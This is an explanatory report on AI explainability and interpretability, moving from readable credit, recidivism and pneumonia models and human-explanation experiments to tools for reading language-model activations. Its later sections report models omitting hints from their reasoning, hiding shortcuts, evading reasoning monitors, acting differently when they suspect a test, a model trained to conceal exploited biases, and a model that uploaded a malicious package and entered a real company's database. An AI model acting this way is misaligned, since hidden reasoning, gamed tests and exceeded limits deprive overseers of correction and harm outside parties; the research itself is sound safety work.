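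The questions also assume that getting an explanation means accepting less accuracy, which isn't always true. The ICO and Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that some experts call the trade-off artificial, but they wanted a clear choice that would show how much jurors valued explanations, and why. This is a reasonable way to study people's values, but it can't show that a hospital actually faces the choice. Jurors who chose accuracy over an explanation would presumably have taken both if they could.

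### What a vote can settle

Public preferences are useful for deciding how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth, because experts have no special authority on that question. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a rule entitling everyone to an explanation of every AI decision may go against what citizens want, and that requirements should vary by field. Their evidence supports this for urgent medical decisions where the more accurate system really is opaque. It is much weaker evidence about lending, which neither jury considered.

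A majority's preference is a weaker reason to refuse an explanation to someone who wants one. For kidney matching, three of the 36 jurors chose a system that gave at least a partial explanation, and a patient who keeps missing out on a transplant might well agree with them. If people have a moral right to explanations, as Vredenburgh argues, a majority can't take it away. Public opinion also can't determine whether an interpretable model would miss more strokes, or whether an explanation matches what a model did.

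These studies are an even poorer guide to how much to spend on interpretability research. The researchers mostly asked about explanations for people affected by a decision, not about whether engineers should be able to find a hidden fault in a frontier model. A patient may not want to know how a stroke system works but still want somebody to be able to check it. Some jurors in Manchester argued similarly that nobody could improve the most accurate system if nobody could question how it reached a diagnosis.

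## Experiments on the cost and usefulness of explanations

In the citizens' juries, the most accurate system scored 20 percentage points higher than the fully explained one. Comparisons of real models on tabular data usually find a much smaller gap, often a percentage point or less, but for language models the gap is very large. Even an explanation that sacrifices little accuracy is useful only if it helps somebody and describes the model correctly, and experiments have cast doubt on both.

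### Simple models on tables of facts

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once an analyst has prepared it properly.

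Part of the argument is that readable models make it easier for analysts to look at the results, find mistakes in the data and try again. Researchers typically leave out this process when they compare methods. They run several on a fixed dataset and pick a winner by a small margin. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and reworking the data improved the results significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones.

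One way to find a good simple model is to search for the set of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. A program called CORELS used this approach on the Florida records behind the COMPAS controversy and produced three rules in under a minute:

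1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used a simple formula with even fewer inputs, only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). They also asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each. These people were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits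 of human predictions of recidivism*.

None of these scores is impressive. In ProPublica's data, predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white ones. Farid thinks COMPAS has reached the limit of its accuracy. If the available facts are weak predictors of who will be arrested, a more complex model can't use them to make better predictions.

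The COMPAS results support Rudin less than they first appear to, because the COMPAS formula seems to be secret rather than complex. Two other papers directly tested whether simple models can perform as well as truly complex ones. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used hospital records, and *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) used records of 1,044 Portuguese students and 21,613 house sales near Seattle.

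| Prediction | Measure | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.8576 | 0.8493 (about 0.86 for a 1990s neural network) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Student will fail | Accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Student will fail | Share correct in the highest-scored quarter | 77% | 77% |
| House is worth at least $645,000 | Accuracy | 88% | 89% |
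| House is worth at least $645,000 | Share correct in the highest-scored quarter | 78% | 85% |

Only the last row shows a noticeable gap. In that example, tax assessors have time to inspect a quarter of the houses. Of every 1,000 they visit, 850 would be worth at least $645,000 if they used the opaque model, and 780 if they used the readable one. This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy, partly because a model that gave every house the same answer would be right 75% of the time. A public body that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model should therefore measure accuracy on the decisions it will make.

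The gap may have grown since these tests, because large neural networks have overtaken boosted trees on standard tabular data. Rudin's condition about meaningful features also matters, because raw records such as Nubank's transactions don't meet it.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. This seems more practical, since a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equally accurate. But a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to build a good readable one, so the rule would work best if outsiders could try their own methods on the same data.

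### The asthma rule

The history of the pneumonia figures gives reason to doubt accuracy as a measure. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat low-risk patients at home. The project chose logistic regression even though it scored an AUC of 0.77 on one set of patients, compared with 0.86 for neural networks.

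The reason came from another model in the project, which learned if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

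The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They were more worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see it there and correct it by changing one weight.

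Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with the records of 14,199 patients and a more flexible kind of readable model:

risk score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

Each *f* is a curve whose shape the program learns from the data. The curve for age is low for patients under 50 and highest from about 85. The model has 46 such curves and 10 terms for pairs of variables, so a doctor could view the whole model as 56 graphs. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains the latter two as well.

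Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same care. Correcting the fault would probably have made the model safer but lowered its test score. Someone could have found the fault without looking inside the model, by comparing its predictions for pairs of patients who differed only in asthma, but only if they had already thought to check asthma. The pneumonia project is therefore better evidence for interpretability than any of the five cases of documented harm, even though no patient was hurt. Recognizing the fault also required readers who knew medicine, because nothing in the graph itself shows that it is wrong.

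### A language model built to be readable

A model made of 56 graphs can't write a letter, so a readable language model has to be some kind of neural network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train one. Transformers are the type of network behind today's chatbots. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses nearly all its weights, and it can spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts.

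Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code in much the usual way, adjusting the weights to predict what comes next. But after every adjustment, they kept only the largest weights in each block and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually tightened the limit, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. With so few connections per unit, there is little benefit in spreading a concept across many units.

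To measure readability, they gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers which type it is, and a later step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

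Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and when they tested this, it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction meets the demanding standard of Sharkey and colleagues, though only for brackets. Gao and colleagues worked through only three tasks by hand, which they picked because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

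A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A developer with a fixed budget would instead get a much weaker model. Enlarging the network without adding non-zero weights improved both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even Nubank's credit network, which is small compared with chatbots, is several times that size.

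Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and study them for patterns that also occur in larger ones. They do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to pick the other mark. So far this has worked only on two toy tasks. If it also worked for something like deception, developers could keep the capable dense model and use the sparse one to study it.

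A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at single weights instead of circuits. It found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models individually, far more than in a dense comparison model. It also counts the zeros as trivially explained, which is fair but makes the total look better than it is, because almost any model would score well on that count when 999 in 1,000 of its weights are zero. The share of non-zero weights explained is the more meaningful measure, and raising it doesn't make the models cheaper to run.

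### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common expectation that seeing a model's calculation helps people catch errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In each experiment everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated its price. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount.

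People who saw this short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the price predicted by a model with eight inputs. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small home. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

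| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did seeing the formula make the error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

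Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout of the flat. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation and suggest easy remedies, such as asking users for their own judgement first or flagging unusual cases automatically.

The formula did help the researchers, who could see that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to design a flat whose price it would get wrong. The doctors who found the asthma rule had a similar advantage. Readable models may therefore be more useful to people who examine a model before anyone relies on it than to people who use it for one case after another.

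### Advice that comes with reasons

An explanation might still help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies had mostly reported benefits where the AI was much better than the people it advised. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have helped people, but relying on the AI alone would have been more accurate.

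Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each version of each task. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw reasons, either as highlighted words or, for the law-school questions, as a short written argument.

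For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most supported its answer. On the other tasks, people and AI also did better together, but explanations didn't significantly improve the results. Explanations prepared by a human expert made no significant improvement either.

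Explanations also had a more worrying effect that is not visible in the averages: they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 reviews and gets 160 wrong. If explanations lead people to judge 10 more reviews correctly where the AI is right and 10 fewer where it is wrong, their overall accuracy stays the same, but they miss 10 more of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes on that task were easy to spot.

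A newer experiment found that explanations can also make people less likely to take good advice. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people decide how many loaves an imaginary bread shop should order each day without knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, most of them could take advice from an AI that earned more than people did on average. Those who got no explanation of how the AI worked took its advice 45% of the time. A full explanation of why and how it made its recommendations reduced this to 36%. Those who were told only the steps took the advice 40% of the time, a drop that could be due to chance. On average, people would have earned about 10% more by always following the AI. Altintas and colleagues suspect that seeing the calculation convinced people they could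 do better themselves.

After receiving an explanation, people trusted the AI too much in one experiment and too little in the other. In both, the explanation changed how much people relied on the AI without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Bell and colleagues also tested understanding directly in two studies of 168 people who worked in education or property. Readable models were no easier to understand overall than opaque ones, and people found them more confusing. When shown a decision tree, for example, people often named the fact at the top as the most important even when it wasn't. The comparison favored the opaque models, though, because everyone received a summary of which facts mattered most.

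These experiments are a warning for lawmakers who rely on human reviewers. A bank that shows its loan officers the reasons behind each score can't assume that the officers will catch more errors, and should test whether they do. But most participants were online workers making quick decisions about things that didn't affect them. A borrower who has just been refused a loan will read the reasons more carefully, and she knows whether a late payment listed among them happened. None of the experiments tested whether explanations help the people affected by a decision find such errors.

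### How to explain one decision

Bansal and colleagues produced their highlighted words with LIME, the method that found the snow behind the misclassified husky. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple model around it. For a loan, it works roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's details.
2. Run every copy through the opaque model and record the scores.
3. Give the most weight to the copies that are most like the real applicant.
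4. Find the weighted sum of the details that best reproduces those scores.
5. Report the details with the largest weights as the reasons.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. For example, a credit model might put the risk of default at 5% for anyone using up to 60% of their card limit. Above that, the risk rises by one percentage point for each extra point of use, until it reaches 25% at 80% use. An applicant is using 50% of her limit, and for simplicity all the copies count equally.

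| Card use in the altered copies | Best-fitting line | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | Flat | Card use made no difference. |
| 20% to 80% | Risk rises by about 0.26 points for each point of use | Higher card use raises your risk. |

Both lines fit their copies correctly, but neither shows the jump at 60%, which she would most want to know about. Someone has to choose the range, and an applicant who reads only the final sentence can't tell which one they chose.

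Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because one that matched the model everywhere could simply replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the decisions, and an applicant doesn't know whether hers is among them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, while an explanation fitted to its results reproduces the same predictions from race, which is correlated with both. A defendant would then read that race was the reason when the model had never used it. Rudin suggests calling such accounts summaries or trends instead of explanations.

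The first part of Rudin's argument is weaker than she intends, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about one decision. For example, a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her without the late payment. The point about race is more serious because it shows that an explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. LIME avoids that mistake if it varies only the model's inputs. But some of the altered copies it creates may describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's answers about them may be meaningless.

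### Picture explanations that ignore the model

Many explanations of image models are saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. These maps can look convincing just because they follow the outlines of objects. A program that only traces edges will outline a dog neatly, but its output contains no information about how a network recognised the dog.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for catching maps that don't show what a network has learned. If a model calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the weights show how sensitive the answer is to each input, so an explanation based on sensitivity has to change when the weights do. The same should hold for a large network. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. Random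 weights erase what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing it. In the second test, researchers train another copy of the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compare the maps again.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed by producing maps that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that use the network's unmodified sensitivities did respond to random weights.

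*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the images used. The paper used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in these images, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The method's original failure on other images therefore did not prove that it never works.

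Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer image model and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. However, a map could pass the check by changing with the weights and still mark the wrong part of the picture. Even a correct map only shows which parts of the picture the network used. In Rudin's example, the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for a picture of a husky looked essentially the same.

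### When the explainer has something to gain

The checks above are most useful to people who want to find out how a model works. A bank in a dispute with a customer has a different aim. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues assume that the company giving the explanation wants an accurate model and an explanation that neither the customer nor an examiner can contest. Their argument runs as follows:

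1. An opaque model's decision has no single correct after-the-fact explanation.
2. Different methods and settings therefore give different answers, and nothing establishes which one is right.
3. The company chooses the method and the settings.
4. So it can choose an explanation that suits it, and the customer has no basis for objecting.

This can happen without the company cheating. The bank in the card-use example could pick the narrow range and report that card use made no difference, which would be true of the copies it tested. Deliberate manipulation of explanations makes the problem worse, but Bordt and colleagues think the ordinary freedom of choice is enough to cause it.

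The first premise is the questionable one, because some statements about a model are true or false, including statements about what it would have decided if one fact had been different. A regulator with access to the model can check these statements, but the company still chooses which ones the customer hears.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and its settings before any dispute arises, or by running the explanation itself. Either would prevent a company from choosing whichever method or settings gave a convenient answer, though the chosen method might still be poor. The problem is much smaller when engineers use the same tools to look for faults in their own model, because a flattering explanation doesn't help them. It is also smaller with a readable model. A lender that uses the five-line scorecard can decide whether to mention the late payment or the card balance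 first, but anyone with a copy of the scorecard can see if the lender has left one out.

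## What examining the internals of language models has revealed

A bank that explains its model's decisions after the fact can choose explanations that suit it. A language model's written reasoning often leaves out things that affected its answer, though it may seem more trustworthy than the bank's explanations. Developers have therefore begun to examine the models' activations as well. They have found things that don't appear in the models' writing, but the tool whose output is easiest to read also produces many false statements.

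### What written reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning is complete. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model answered B without the hint and C with it, the hint had probably changed the answer and should have appeared in the reasoning. It appeared in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

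Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a big improvement.

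Developers try to avoid this by keeping written reasoning out of the scoring, but they don't always succeed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally scored the reasoning. The company traced the fault to misconfigured software. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

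Newer models have the same problem, and it may be worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic cites its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 as evidence that models leave things out of their reasoning.

### Probes: looking for one concept

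The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which looks for a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. To build one for deception, the researcher collects passages in which a model does and doesn't deceive, records the activations for each, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe can then score any new activation:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

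Each *h* is a number in the activation and each *w* is its weight. The arithmetic is the same as in the borrower's scorecard, except that the inputs have no names. For example, if the activation is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.8. If the researcher has set the alarm at 1, the probe flags the passage. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but calculating the score still takes almost no computation compared with running the model.

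A probe finds only what somebody trained it to find, and it can learn the wrong thing. If all the deceptive examples in its training data were about money, it might detect money instead of deception. Henry (2026) cautions in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on monitoring, that his probes detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. A deception probe might therefore react to a model summarising a novel about a con man. Henry also cites work by Bailey and colleagues that made a probe miss every case it was meant to catch, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training.

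### Sparse autoencoders: breaking an activation into parts

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody chose in advance. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation by adding up a few patterns, called features, from a long list. Training looks for patterns *d* and amounts *a* that minimise the average of

‖*h* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …)

The part between the double bars is the difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and the error is the sum of the squares of its numbers. As in the search for simple rules about reoffending, λ sets a penalty, this time for using features, which pushes most of the amounts to zero. The activation for a sentence about boats on the Thames might be rebuilt as 0.8 of one feature plus 0.5 of another.

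The features have no names, so a person or another model has to read the passages in which each one is strongest and work out what those passages have in common. If they are all about rivers, the feature probably represents rivers.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that each feature typically combines a huge number of a network's units, which makes it hard to trace how one feature leads to another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the list of features can have unpredictable gaps. A researcher may never know that a model has a concept the list lacks. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls it a valuable tool.

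### Natural language autoencoders: turning an activation into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training works like this:

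1. Run some text through the original model and record the activation *h* at one word and one layer.
2. Insert *h* into the verbaliser's input in place of a word, and have the verbaliser write a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Give *z*, but not *h*, to the reconstructor, which produces its own version of the activation, *R*(*z*).
4. Measure how far *R*(*z*) is from *h*.
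5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small one.
6. Repeat with many more activations.

The objective is to minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare *L* with the error *L*₀ from always guessing the average activation:

share explained = 1 − *L*/*L*₀

If the average guess has an error of 1 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.3, the share explained is 70%. The versions tested reached 60% to 80%.

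Two plain copies of the model couldn't do this, because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone brought the share explained to about 30–40%. It also gave the descriptions a readable style, which they kept through the later training.

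### Why a small error doesn't make a description true

The formula for *L* does not reward true descriptions. If the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for soup" for every passage about finance and "a football match" for every passage about medicine, and the reconstructor learned this code, the error would be small even though every description was false.

The worry about a hidden code is realistic, since some early runs without the training on summaries drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished versions for such a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

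Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The wrong name still pointed the reconstructor towards the right subject, so it could have helped to reduce the reconstruction error. Removing a true statement from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were true. During training, the reconstructions steadily improved, while the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly the same.

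People can catch these mistakes by checking them against the text the model was processing, but they can't check a statement about what the model is planning or concealing this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on broad themes and on statements that recur at several neighbouring words, because both were more accurate in the cases the researchers could check. They also recommend confirming anything important by another method.

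Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. In the verbaliser's description of the model's activations, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random changes of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

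A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, some of the couplets ended in "mouse" or "house", and others made little sense.

The descriptions have also helped researchers find faults in training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the reply, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, sometimes before anything in the question hinted at it. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could have found these examples by searching the training data, without access to activations, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

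### Awareness of being tested

Frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, which makes safety tests a less reliable guide to how they behave in ordinary use. Developers used to look for this awareness mainly in what the model wrote.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, reports how often the descriptions showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the figure for the company's own coding sessions.

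| Type of conversation | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. In the coding sessions, both flagged conversations were about designing tests, so they were probably false alarms. The descriptions flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 sets of tests the researchers examined, while the model's writing did so in only one.

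These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the whole conversation if any description mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would be wrongly flagged. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. This happened in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, apparently because the 50 points often missed the few sentences that mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model is aware of being tested.

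The comparisons hold up fairly well. Pushing the activations towards a pattern associated with testing raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, using an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment that Henry summarises. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it wrote in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test. Researchers took the difference between its activations for phrases such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and used it to push the model away from treating the situation as fictional. The model then mentioned tests less often, and it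 misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases with some versions of the push, although in 5% or less with most. Random pushes had neither effect.

The original score of zero was therefore partly due to the model recognising the tests. However, even the worst result was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Outside testing alone would have shown only the zero, so this is among the clearest cases in which access to a model's internals changed the meaning of a safety result.

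### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether a tool finds hidden faults by deliberately putting one in a model. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the programs that score AI answers during training. For example, the programs were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

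The auditor, an AI agent, had to establish that the model behaved oddly because it was exploiting known flaws in the scoring, and finding the chocolate was not enough to show this.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they could use natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time when they couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders, for example, could show a feature for chocolate in recipes but didn't show how it related to the scoring.

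The improvement is large, but even the better auditors failed more than 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

Searching the training data could be just as useful. Auditors who could search the documents from the model's early training often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoders gave them no extra help. Auditors who could search all the training data, including the later stages, tended to look in the wrong place, so the autoencoders improved their results. A regulator that wants to find hidden faults should therefore ask for training records as well as access to activations.

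The planted flaw may also have been easier to find than one that emerged by accident during training. The model had read documents describing the planted flaw, so its activations could contain something close to a name for it. An accidental flaw might have no such description. The choice of layer mattered too, since a version that read activations from later in the network found individual biases but not the reason for them.

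### Anthropic's inquiry into its own break-ins

Anthropic's models were among those that broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. Claude's task was to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret string. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

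Anthropic first disclosed the case in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It then thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it took them for part of the exercise. In September, after a longer inquiry, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote. These were some of the inquiry's findings on Mythos 5:

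| What Anthropic did | What it found |
|---|---|
| Read the written reasoning | The model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at 1% of its actions |
| Showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Interrupted the task to ask about possible real harm | The model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, or 27% when told that the operators wouldn't see the answer |
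| Replayed a key moment with clearer signs that the internet was real | The reasoning mentioned this possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but the model went ahead just as often |
| Described the activations at 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated | The description suggested it was real at 44 of them (19%) |

The replays are the strongest evidence. If the model had gone ahead only because of the claim in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, signs to the contrary should have stopped it more often. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from uploading by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of the replays. Anthropic needed to be able to run the model for these experiments but didn't need to read its activations.

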